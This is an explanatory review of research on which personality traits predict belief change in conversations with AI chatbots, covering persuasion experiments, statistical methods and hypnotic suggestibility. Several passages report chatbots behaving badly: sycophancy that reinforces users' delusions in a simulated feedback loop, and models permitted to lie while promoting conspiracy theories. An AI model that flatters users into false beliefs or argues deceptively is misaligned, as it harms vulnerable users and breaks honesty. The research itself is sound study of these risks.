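# Which Personality Traits Predict Belief Change in Conversations with AI

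## What it means for a trait to predict belief change

Conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what people believe. Someone may come away supporting a tax policy they discussed, or doubting a conspiracy theory they had believed. After months of heavy use, a small number of people have become convinced that the chatbot is conscious, or that they have made a great scientific discovery with its help. Many others have similar conversations without changing their minds.

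Personality is one possible reason for the difference. In psychology, a trait is a relatively stable difference between people that a questionnaire or test can measure. Several traits look like plausible candidates: hypnotic suggestibility (how strongly a person responds to suggestions after a hypnotic induction), absorption (a tendency to become immersed in stories, images and sensations), schizotypy (odd beliefs and unusual perceptions that resemble mild features of schizophrenia), loneliness, and cognitive style (a person's habitual way of reasoning). Testing any of them requires a measure of belief change, which is the difference between a person's confidence in a claim before and after a conversation. A change counts whether confidence rises or falls, and whether the claim is true or false.

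### Persuasion, unusual beliefs and delusions

Discussions of chatbots and belief often run together three outcomes that have little in common except that somebody's mind changed.

The mildest kind of belief change is ordinary persuasion, a shift of some points on a question where reasonable people disagree. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind and published them in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated the statement again. A change in rating may not come with a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations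 on attitudes and their effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition.

Coming to hold an unusual belief is a bigger step, because most informed people reject the claim. Chatbots can cause this change too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. However, one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracies.

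The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) adopts this definition. Most people who believe conspiracy theories are not delusional in this sense. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-5.2 presented counterevidence to people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their average confidence fell from about 80 to 66 on a 100-point scale. So a trait that makes people responsive to evidence could predict large belief change in that experiment but be unrelated to delusions, or even protect against them.

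Delusions are also too rare for a typical experiment to detect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in *An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026). At that rate, a study of 3,000 people would include about two people with such signs.

The term AI-associated delusions refers to delusional beliefs that arise or grow during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. The press prefers "AI psychosis", which, as Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) explains, is a media label for several distinct phenomena, not a diagnosis. The label also fits poorly, because most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can include. Even the narrower term is hard to apply. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues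 (2026) had pairs of clinically experienced raters read 185 reports of harm collected by a support group. The raters judged delusions present in 102, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Many accounts of these cases blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when that is not warranted. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it to training. Developers adjust a model towards replies that human raters score highly, and raters, like most people, tend to favour replies that confirm what they already think. Dohnány and colleagues propose that this can create a loop in which the chatbot endorses a user's belief, the endorsement strengthens it, and the user then expresses the stronger belief to the chatbot. They tested this in a simulation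 where one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Over 300 conversations, paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result is much better evidence of how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than of how a person would respond.

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues for a stance that the researchers chose, often against the person's own. Different traits may well predict who is persuaded by a chatbot that disagrees with them and who is swayed by one that flatters them.

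### How far chatbots move people on average

Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, a persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and 15.2 points if they initially disagreed with the stance. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

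Those models date from May 2025 or earlier. With newer ones, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the group's average, and it lets researchers compare results from different scales.) They also cite a living (continually updated) meta-analysis of nine trials, in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

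*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants to compare AI persuaders with human ones, and found no significant overall difference (0.02). That figure looks much smaller, but it compares the two kinds of persuader and so doesn't estimate how far a chatbot moves anyone. The result gives some reason to start from older research on human persuasion, though findings varied considerably across the studies, and two persuaders can have the same average effect while moving different people.

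An average doesn't show how much people differ. A mean shift of 9.4 points could come from everyone moving about nine points, or from a third of people moving about 28 points and the rest not moving at all. A trait could predict belief change only in the second case, where some people moved more than others.

### Moderators

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. To find out whether a trait is one, researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation about something unrelated, and fit a model of this form:

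change = a + b1(trait) + b2(conversation) + b3(trait × conversation)

Here "conversation" equals 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the controls. For a control, the last two terms vanish and the expected change is a + b1(trait). For someone who had the persuasive chat it is a + b1(trait) + b2 + b3(trait). Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the conversation on a person with a given trait score:

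effect = b2 + b3(trait)

The b1 term, which has dropped out, describes how the beliefs of people with the trait change between two ratings regardless of what they talked about. The b2 term is the conversation's effect on someone who scores zero on the trait. Only b3 describes susceptibility, which is how much further the same conversation moves people who score higher.

Suppose high scorers on some trait go from 60 to 70 on a belief scale after talking with a chatbot, low scorers go from 30 to 40, and the controls' scores do not change.

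| | Before | After control chat | After persuasive chat | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Low scorers | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The trait predicts belief very well, but it doesn't predict how much belief changes. High scorers are 30 points more convinced than low scorers both before and after the conversation, so a survey taken afterward would show a strong link between the trait and believing what the chatbot said. But b3 is zero because everyone moved ten points.

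If the high scorers reach 75 instead, they have moved five points further than the low scorers. This difference reflects susceptibility if the high-scoring controls stayed at 60. If those controls rose to 65 after chatting about something irrelevant, the extra five points are part of b1, and the conversation itself still moved both groups by ten points. Without a control group, researchers cannot tell these cases apart.

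Ratings in a control group can change because of regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly noise, so people selected for a high first rating will tend to give a lower second one even if nothing happens in between. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, so some regression was likely. Belief fell by 1.4 points among controls, who talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system, and by 14.6 points among those who heard counterevidence. Regression thus accounts for at most about a tenth of the larger drop. In a study without controls, it could account for much more of a difference between trait groups if people high in the trait give noisier ratings.

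Random assignment does not remove ceiling effects. On a 0-to-100 scale, a person who starts at 92 can rise by at most eight points. Suppose a conversation would otherwise raise everyone's belief by 15 points, but people high in a trait start at 92 and people low in it start at 50. The first group will gain eight points and the second 15, so the trait will seem to protect against persuasion when the difference comes only from the scale's upper limit. A similar effect may contribute to the larger shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues saw among people who initially disagreed, since those people had more room to move on the scale. If so, any trait associated with initial disagreement would look like susceptibility to persuasion.

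Interactions are also hard to estimate. The b3 term is a difference between two differences, and when a trait splits the sample in half, its margin of error is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect therefore takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Even with 2,566 people in their main comparison, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish an effect of 0.060 standard deviations among participants who trusted their platform from one of 0.021 among those who did not. Researchers who test enough traits in small samples can also find interactions that aren't real. In one *Just the Facts* experiment, the conversation moved women about eight points more than men, but three other experiments with much the same design found no such gap.

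Tailoring a message to the individual barely makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gain at 0.43 points, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. This is decent evidence that people do not differ much in which arguments work on them. It is weak evidence about b3, because if some people were more easily moved by every argument, the same message would still be best for everybody and tailoring would gain nothing.

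### Correlation, explained variance and odds ratios

Most research on traits reports one of three statistics. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Explained variance is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a trait that correlates at 0.2 with belief change accounts for 4% of the variation in belief change. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another.

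Odds ratios tend to make effects sound larger than they are. In *Just the Facts*, 75 of 324 believers crossed to the disbelieving side of the scale after hearing counterevidence, compared with 3 of 197 controls. The proportion who crossed was about 15 times as high, but the odds ratio is about 19. Explained variance can be misread too, because it depends on what is being compared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims a chatbot made explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects between experimental conditions. That figure doesn't measure how much any factor explains the differences between individual people.

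### Susceptibility and exposure

Outside experiments, people choose whether to talk with a chatbot, what to talk about, and for how long. A trait can also predict who changes their beliefs purely through these differences in exposure. For example, if lonely people spend four hours a day with a chatbot and other people spend ten minutes, a larger share of lonely people may change their beliefs even if each conversation has the same effect on both groups.

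In a field experiment, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of the chatbot. For eight weeks, one version worked arguments against the participant's view of universal basic income into its replies whenever the topic came up naturally. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of these participants never encountered it. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a tenth of the shift after the single open conversation.

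Low exposure was only part of the explanation. Even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their beliefs didn't change any more. A passing remark is a weaker treatment than a sustained argument, so counting hours or messages is a crude way to measure exposure. A trait that leads people into long, focused conversations on one subject could have more influence than one that leads them to use chatbots often.

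For AI-associated delusions, it is even harder to separate how susceptible people are from how much they use chatbots, because researchers didn't assign people to conversations and the reports have no comparison group. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, at 20%. That could mean that people who want company are easier to draw into a delusion, or that they talk with chatbots for longer. It could also mean that a developing delusion had already isolated them, leaving them with only the chatbot to talk to.

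## Whether some people are persuadable in general

Some people might change their minds more than others in a conversation because they are easier to persuade of anything. If such a general trait existed, decades of research on speeches, pamphlets and adverts would apply to chatbots too, and one questionnaire might identify who is most likely to be persuaded by a chatbot. Psychologists have looked for this trait since the 1950s and found little evidence for it, though many of the studies that seem to count against it could not have detected a weak one.

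### The search for a general trait

Carl Hovland and Irving Janis led the best-known early search for general persuadability, at Yale. They used the term "persuasibility factor" for any attribute that makes some people consistently more responsive than others to one or more kinds of persuasive message. Janis and Hovland (1959) explained in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* that earlier researchers had mostly studied factors that matter for a single topic. For example, Bettelheim and Janowitz reported in 1950 that fascist pamphlets appealed most to men who were already intolerant of Jews, or who were tolerant but insecure and full of pent-up hostility. This finding helps predict who will accept anti-Semitic propaganda, but it gives no reason to think a pamphlet about taxes would persuade the same men.

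A trait can predict persuadability across topics, but how well it does so can still depend on the speaker, the style of argument or the medium. In one study that Janis and Hovland cite, students who were influenced more by authority figures than by their peers tended to be more self-confident. An expert and a friend might therefore persuade different people of the same thing.

Janis and Hovland were mainly looking for "unbound" factors, which would matter whatever the message and whoever delivered it. They imagined a separate equation for each type of message, predicting belief change from a person's attributes X1, X2 and so on:

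change (type A) = wA1(X1) + wA2(X2) + …

change (type B) = wB1(X1) + wB2(X2) + …

An unbound factor would have a sizeable weight in every equation, while a bound factor would have a large weight in some and a weight near zero in others. They treated the distinction as a matter of degree, and warned that a factor can look general until someone tests it on a new type of communication. For example, a factor might work for one-way mass media but not for direct, two-way conversation. Much of the older research used text or video that people could not reply to, so its findings may not apply to chatbots.

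### McGuire's model

In the Yale account, a person has to pay attention to a message, understand it and then accept it. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire combined attention and understanding into one step, reception, and called acceptance yielding:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Here P(yielding) is the chance that someone who has taken in the message accepts it. Many traits should raise one of the two probabilities and lower the other. An intelligent person is more likely to follow a difficult argument, but also more likely to notice its flaws.

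Suppose that, as a trait goes from low to high, the chance of reception rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of yielding falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The first row of this table gives the chance of belief change for an ordinary message. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| | Low on the trait | Middle | High on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
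| Message that nearly everyone follows | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Message that everyone is equally ready to accept | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

With an ordinary message, people with middling scores on the trait change most, because low scorers usually miss the argument and high scorers usually resist it. For example, if the chance of taking in the argument equals the trait score t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of then accepting it is 1 − t, the chance of change is t(1 − t), which is largest when t is 0.5. Change peaks in the middle only when the trait substantially affects both steps.

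A pattern like this is easy to miss. The correlation between the trait and belief change in the first row is zero, even though people in the middle are about one and a half times as likely to change their minds as people at either end. The interaction term b3 in a standard moderator model would also be zero, because it only measures whether susceptibility rises or falls in a straight line. Comparing the top half of the sample with the bottom half would miss the pattern too.

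The other rows are hard to reconcile with a general trait, because the same attribute predicts resistance to one message and susceptibility to another. Conversations with chatbots may be closest to the second row, where reception is high for nearly everyone and differences in persuasion come from differences in yielding, because a chatbot can rephrase an argument until its user follows it. This is an extrapolation from the model, which is flexible enough to fit a rising, falling, humped or flat relationship after the fact. A serious test therefore has to measure reception separately, for example by asking people what the message contained.

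Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood used McGuire's model as the framework for a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. They found the predicted hump for self-esteem, with moderate self-esteem making people easier to influence than low or high self-esteem. The more intelligent people were, the harder they were to influence. This looks like the second row of the table, as one would expect if most of the messages were simple enough for everybody to follow. Neither result shows a general trait of persuadability, but the self-esteem result is a good reason not to dismiss a trait because its correlation with belief change is near zero.

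### The Big Five and the Dark Triad

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and a liking for novelty), conscientiousness (self-control and orderliness), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (warmth and a wish for harmony) and emotional stability (calmness, the opposite of neuroticism). The Dark Triad adds three antisocial traits: narcissism (self-importance), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

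Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, tested all eight with 1,199 Americans recruited online in November 2018. Participants rated their support, from 0 to 10, for slowing the economy to counter climate change. They then read a counterargument to their own position, presented as coming from an unbiased expert report, and rated their support again. They repeated the procedure for free trade and protectionism. On each issue, about 43% of participants moved towards the counterargument, by an average of 2.6 points on climate and 2.2 on trade, and more than a quarter of those who moved switched sides.

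Conscientious people changed their views less, although they rated the counterarguments as more reasonable. Narcissistic people changed their views more. Among those who changed their views at all, extraverts and people high in psychopathy were more likely to switch sides, and agreeable people were less likely to. Openness, emotional stability and Machiavellianism made no clear difference to how much people changed their views or whether they switched sides.

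These effects are small. Nai and colleagues plot their coefficients on a scale from −0.3 to 0.3. In the kind of model they used for the amount of movement, even a coefficient of 0.3 would mean only about 35% more movement for each standard deviation increase in a trait. The average participant moved a little over one point on an 11-point scale, so 35% more would be around 0.4 points. The conscientiousness effect was significant only when Nai and colleagues pooled the two issues.

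Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted the direction of each trait's effect on persuasion, and only the prediction for conscientiousness held. Agreeableness, extraversion, narcissism and psychopathy each had the opposite effect to the one predicted on at least one outcome. Five significant results across eight traits and two outcomes is more than chance alone would usually produce, so some traits may well be related to persuasion, but the researchers could not have used them to identify persuadable people in advance.

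The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Some people give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. Nai and colleagues excluded the 8% to 9% who moved away from the counterargument. If those people were answering inconsistently, about as many others would have moved towards the counterargument by chance, and those others would make up around a fifth of the people the study counted as persuaded. Conscientious people presumably fill in questionnaires more carefully, so they could look resistant to persuasion only because their answers are more consistent.

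Research on online debates points the other way on agreeableness. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) reports that data on people's agreeableness helped a model predict who would change their beliefs after reading factual exchanges, and interprets this as a sign that agreeable people are more open to factual arguments. The improvement was slight, with the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rising from 0.46 to 0.49. Nai and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may soften their stated view to avoid conflict without really being persuaded, which might reconcile the two findings. Janis and Hovland had excluded such surface conformity from their definition of opinion change. Before-and-after ratings cannot distinguish it from real persuasion, and people may feel more need to be polite to a chatbot that is talking to them than to an anonymous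 report.

### Evidence that different groups respond alike

Some political scientists doubt that people differ much in persuadability. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from many randomised experiments that groups who strongly disagree still respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Compared with a control group, the article moved Republicans in an online sample by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. In a sample of policy professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29.

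Coppock treats this as parallel movement, and it is persuasive evidence against the theory that unwelcome arguments backfire. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error, so party was a moderator by the usual definition. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), John Sides asked whether movement is still parallel when one party shifts two or three times as much as the other. He also acknowledged Coppock's answer that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal when people express them on a survey scale.

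The strong form of the claim is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock concedes is easy to refute. The weak form is only that information doesn't move people in opposite directions. This is compatible with a general trait of persuadability, because everyone could move in the same direction while some people moved three times as far as others.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants watched campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then rated the candidates. The campaign adverts shifted ratings by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference in the effect on Democrats, Republicans and independents.

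They conclude that the effectiveness of adverts does not vary greatly from person to person. Their design does not support that conclusion for personality, because they compared people by party and by state and, as they acknowledge, did not measure personality type or need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thought). If each party contained the same mixture of persuadable and stubborn people, the party averages would match however much individuals differed. Jamie Druckman, another of Coppock's critics, made the related objection that Coppock's book does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message.

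The party comparisons were also not very precise relative to such a small effect. The estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.035 points with a standard error of the same size, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.1, twice the average effect. The adverts had little effect on either party, but one party could still have moved several times as far as the other.

A small average effect limits how persuadable anyone can be, provided nobody moves backwards. If a persuadable tenth of the audience accounted for the whole 0.05-point effect, they would have moved half a point each. The same reasoning puts almost no limit on persuasion by chatbots, since a tenth of the participants could in principle account for Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4-point average by moving 94 points each. Shifts that large are implausible, but the example shows why similar responses to adverts are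 poor evidence of similar responses to long conversations.

### Telling a weak trait from no trait

Recent chatbot experiments show how a trait's weak effect can go undetected. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then received advice on five of the questions, usually in a conversation with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In three experiments, participants also filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which measures general persuadability about as directly as a questionnaire can.

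Within each experiment, scores on the scale were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three experiments, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded, which was clearly statistically significant (p = 0.005). With success rates of around 70%, this is equivalent to a correlation slightly below 0.1, so the scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who changed their answer in a given conversation.

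A study needs roughly 7.84/r² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, or about 780 people for a correlation of 0.1. The first of the three experiments had 123. With one conversation each, a sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about one time in five. The individual results are therefore much what we would expect if the trait were real but weak, and someone who saw only one of them could easily have concluded that the trait didn't exist.

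It is less clear whether the scale measures a single trait. One of its ten subscales, need for cognition, accounted for most of the association, and people who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade. No other subscale's association remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This would fit with persuadability being mostly a by-product of how people think. The association could also be specific to reasoning puzzles, where thinking hard is an obvious defence, and be weaker when a chatbot is offering sympathy or praise.

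A null result supports the claim that there is no general trait of persuadability only if its margin of error is narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter. Even then, the result applies only to the questionnaire used, because people might differ in persuadability in a way it doesn't measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how widely rating changes vary in the persuasion and control groups. For example, if the changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 15 points, a conversation that moved everyone by nine points would leave the standard deviation at 15. A conversation that moved a random third of people by 28 points and nobody else would raise it to about 20. This comparison would reveal differences in susceptibility without any measure of personality, but only for that one conversation.

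To find out whether the differences are general, researchers would have to try to persuade the same people repeatedly, on unrelated topics and from different sources. They should also choose at random which side to argue, so that a person who simply agrees with every statement doesn't look persuadable. If there is no general trait, how far people move on one topic will be unrelated to how far they move on the next. If there is a weak one, the correlation between topics, ρ, will be small but positive, and averaging over k topics will make it easier to see:

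reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's average scores that comes from stable differences between them. If the correlation between topics is only 0.05, one conversation has a reliability of 0.05, but the average of 20 conversations has a reliability of about 0.5. If the true correlation is zero, reliability stays at zero however many conversations people have. Jones and colleagues have released data covering up to five conversations per person on unrelated questions. Researchers could use these data for a first attempt at this test with chatbots, as long as they account for some participants having a helpful model and others a consistently misleading one.

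## Hypnotic suggestibility and absorption

General persuadability is at best a weak trait, but a more specific trait could still matter in a particular kind of conversation. Hypnotic suggestibility is an obvious candidate because hypnotists, like chatbots, work almost entirely through words, and some people respond to a hypnotist's words by finding that they cannot bend an arm or by hearing music that isn't playing. Hypnotic suggestibility and absorption, the trait psychologists most often link to it, both help predict who will have unusual experiences in the right setting, but it is much less clear that either predicts who will change their beliefs.

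### Measuring hypnotic suggestibility

Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer (2024), in *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*, divide hypnosis into three stages. The hypnotist gives an induction, usually instructions to relax, then makes a series of suggestions, and finally ends the session. A scale of hypnotic suggestibility counts how many of a fixed set of suggestions a person responds to. In one item from the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, people hold up their hands and imagine a force pulling them together, and they pass if their hands visibly move. In another, they lock their fingers, hear that the fingers are stuck, and pass if they try to pull them apart and can't.

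Many researchers treat Form C of the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, published in 1962, as the gold standard. A hypnotist gives 12 suggestions to one person at a time. According to *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders*, two of these suggest a movement, two suggest that the person has lost control of a movement, and eight concern perception, memory or thought. The Harvard scale also has 12 suggestions, but a hypnotist can give it to a whole group. More of its suggestions are easy ones about movement, so it is worse at picking out the most responsive people. *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?* (Palfi, Moga and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers used to screen groups with the Harvard scale and then retest only the extreme scorers on Form C.

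The Sussex-Waterloo scale, derived from Form C, has ten suggestions and takes about 40 minutes to give in a lecture hall. Lush, Moga and colleagues (2018), in *The Sussex-Waterloo Scale of Hypnotizability (SWASH)*, gave it to 418 people, mostly students, at two British universities.

| What the hypnotist suggests | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| A force is pulling your hands together | 77% |
| Your outstretched hand is getting heavier and sinking | 72% |
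| Your arm is too stiff to bend | 55% |
| You will draw a tree later, and forget being told to | 40% |
| Your arm is too heavy to lift | 36% |
| You have a sweet or sour taste in your mouth | 31% |
| A mosquito is buzzing around you | 26% |
| You cannot remember what happened in the session | 15% |
| You see only two balls (the picture shows three) | 9% |
| "Happy Birthday" is playing | 5% |

The average participant passed 3.7 of the ten items. Scores form a rough bell curve, and researchers usually call the top 10% to 15% highly suggestible. The label therefore describes people at one end of a continuous range rather than a separate type of person.

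A pass doesn't always mean that the suggestion worked as intended. 40% of participants drew the tree, but fewer than 5% both drew it and reported largely forgetting the instruction. Many of the others may simply have done as they were told. Lush and colleagues therefore also ask people to rate each experience from 0 to 5, and these ratings averaged 1.7.

Hypnotic suggestibility may well be stable for decades, but a single test can measure it quite poorly. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested 50 former Stanford students in the 1980s and found a correlation of 0.71 with their scores from 25 years earlier. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.83, but even 0.54 is high over 25 years. Shorter intervals do not always give higher correlations. Lush and colleagues retested 66 people after about two months and found a correlation of 0.77 for the ratings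 but only 0.56 for the number of suggestions passed. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* reports a correlation of only 0.44 between an in-person Harvard session and an online one.

General personality questionnaires cannot replace these tests. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* notes that hypnotic suggestibility has little or no association with ordinary personality traits. The null and near-null results for the Big Five in persuasion studies therefore leave open whether hypnotic suggestibility predicts belief change.

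### Being hypnotisable and being easily led

Interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept misleading information under questioning, is much closer than hypnotic suggestibility to the everyday sense of being easily led. Psychologists usually measure it with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. People hear a short story and answer questions about it, many of which assume details that were not in the story. Their "yield" score is the number of misleading questions they go along with. The examiner then tells them they have made mistakes and asks the questions again, and their "shift" score is the number of answers they change. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, found yield and shift as two factors in the answers of 560 students.

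*Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which the same people took two different suggestibility tests. Two tests of direct suggestion, where the tester openly states what the person will experience, correlated at 0.62, and in most of these pairs only one test involved hypnosis. Direct and interrogative tests correlated at 0.07, so scores on one account for about 0.5% of the variation in scores on the other. Stein and colleagues suspect that even this small correlation comes from people taking both tests in the same place on the same day.

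The near-zero figure comes from only nine comparisons, several of them from the same studies, but other evidence is consistent with it. More intelligent people tend to score lower on interrogative suggestibility, while intelligence is unrelated to hypnotic suggestibility. People with psychosis tend to score high on tests of interrogative suggestibility and about average on tests of hypnotic suggestibility.

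A correlation of 0.5 between interrogative suggestibility and belief change in chatbot conversations would be remarkably strong. Even then, if hypnotic suggestibility mattered only through its overlap with interrogative suggestibility, its own correlation with belief change would be 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 6,400 people.

Hypnotic suggestibility may not predict how people respond to a placebo, even though placebos also seem to work by suggestion, since people feel better because somebody leads them to expect it. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion* cites research in which placebo and hypnotic measures did not correlate, and describes a study where people high and low in suggestibility got similar pain relief from a placebo. Stein and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

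Conformity, or going along with other people, also differs from hypnotic suggestibility. In an interview with Cosmic Pancakes, the psychologist John Kihlstrom lists social compliance as one kind of suggestibility and says that hypnosis isn't related to every kind. Stein and colleagues report only a weak link between compliance and tests of direct suggestion, whereas interrogative tests mainly measure compliance. But only one of the studies they pooled corrected its scores for people who were just playing along, and the tree-drawing result suggests that such people are common. A correlation between a hypnosis scale and agreement with a chatbot could therefore come from compliance that the scale also picks up.

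### Phenomenological control

Zoltan Dienes, Peter Lush and colleagues propose that responding to a hypnotist is one use of a broader ability, which they call phenomenological control. This is the ability to produce experiences that fit one's goals and expectations without realising one is doing it. Someone high in this ability might feel an imaginary mosquito because a hypnotist mentions one, or feel less pain because that is useful to them.

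The Phenomenological Control Scale uses the same ten types of suggestion as the Sussex-Waterloo scale, but it drops every reference to hypnosis and is presented as a test of what people can experience. In *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026) gave the German version to 299 people online. The average rating was 1.8 out of 5, close to the 1.9 for the original English version. Average ratings for individual suggestions included 3.6 for the heavy hand, 0.6 for the imaginary music and 0.3 for the missing ball. Scores are slightly higher than on the hypnosis version, possibly because fewer people hold back for fear of seeming gullible.

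Lush and Dienes have applied the idea to the rubber hand illusion, in which a researcher strokes a fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and the fake one begins to feel like the participant's own. They and their collaborators reported in 2020 that people with higher scores experience the illusion more strongly. They suspect that some participants generate the feeling because the experiment seems to call for it. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* disputes this. Participants in one of the studies averaged only 1.6 out of 5 on the Sussex-Waterloo scale, so most probably couldn't have vivid hallucinations. This is a good objection to explaining the typical person's illusion by phenomenological control, but the trait could still matter a great deal for the few people at the top of the scale.

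If the proposal is right, a person who hopes that a chatbot is conscious might feel a presence behind its words without any hypnotist or trance. Chatbot experiments would also be harder to interpret. Participants can often guess what researchers hope to find, and someone high in phenomenological control might sincerely feel convinced because the researchers seem to want that. A control conversation about cats and dogs would not remove this problem, because it would give participants no reason to think they were expected to change their minds. The trait would then appear to moderate the persuasive conversation's effect even if the new belief disappeared when the study ended. Asking about the belief again weeks later, in a survey that seems unrelated, would help distinguish lasting belief change from a temporary response to what the researchers seemed to want.

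### Absorption

Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson introduced absorption in *Openness to absorbing and self-altering experiences* (1974). They were looking for questionnaire items that would predict hypnotic suggestibility, and found a cluster of items about becoming completely caught up in something. They interpreted absorption as a disposition to have episodes of total attention, in which perception, imagination and thought all focus on a single object. In their account, the object then seems more real and the person's sense of self can change.

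The Tellegen Absorption Scale has 34 true-or-false statements. Some describe common experiences, such as enjoying the changing shapes of clouds or becoming so involved in a play that one forgets oneself. Others are stranger, such as an item about sensing that someone is present before seeing them, which *The Sensory and Perceptual Scaffolding of Absorption, Inner Speech, and Self* lists in a subscale on extrasensory perception. *Immersion, Absorption, and Spiritual Experience* gives a normal median of 19 and cites a comparison sample in which about 6% of people scored 29 or more.

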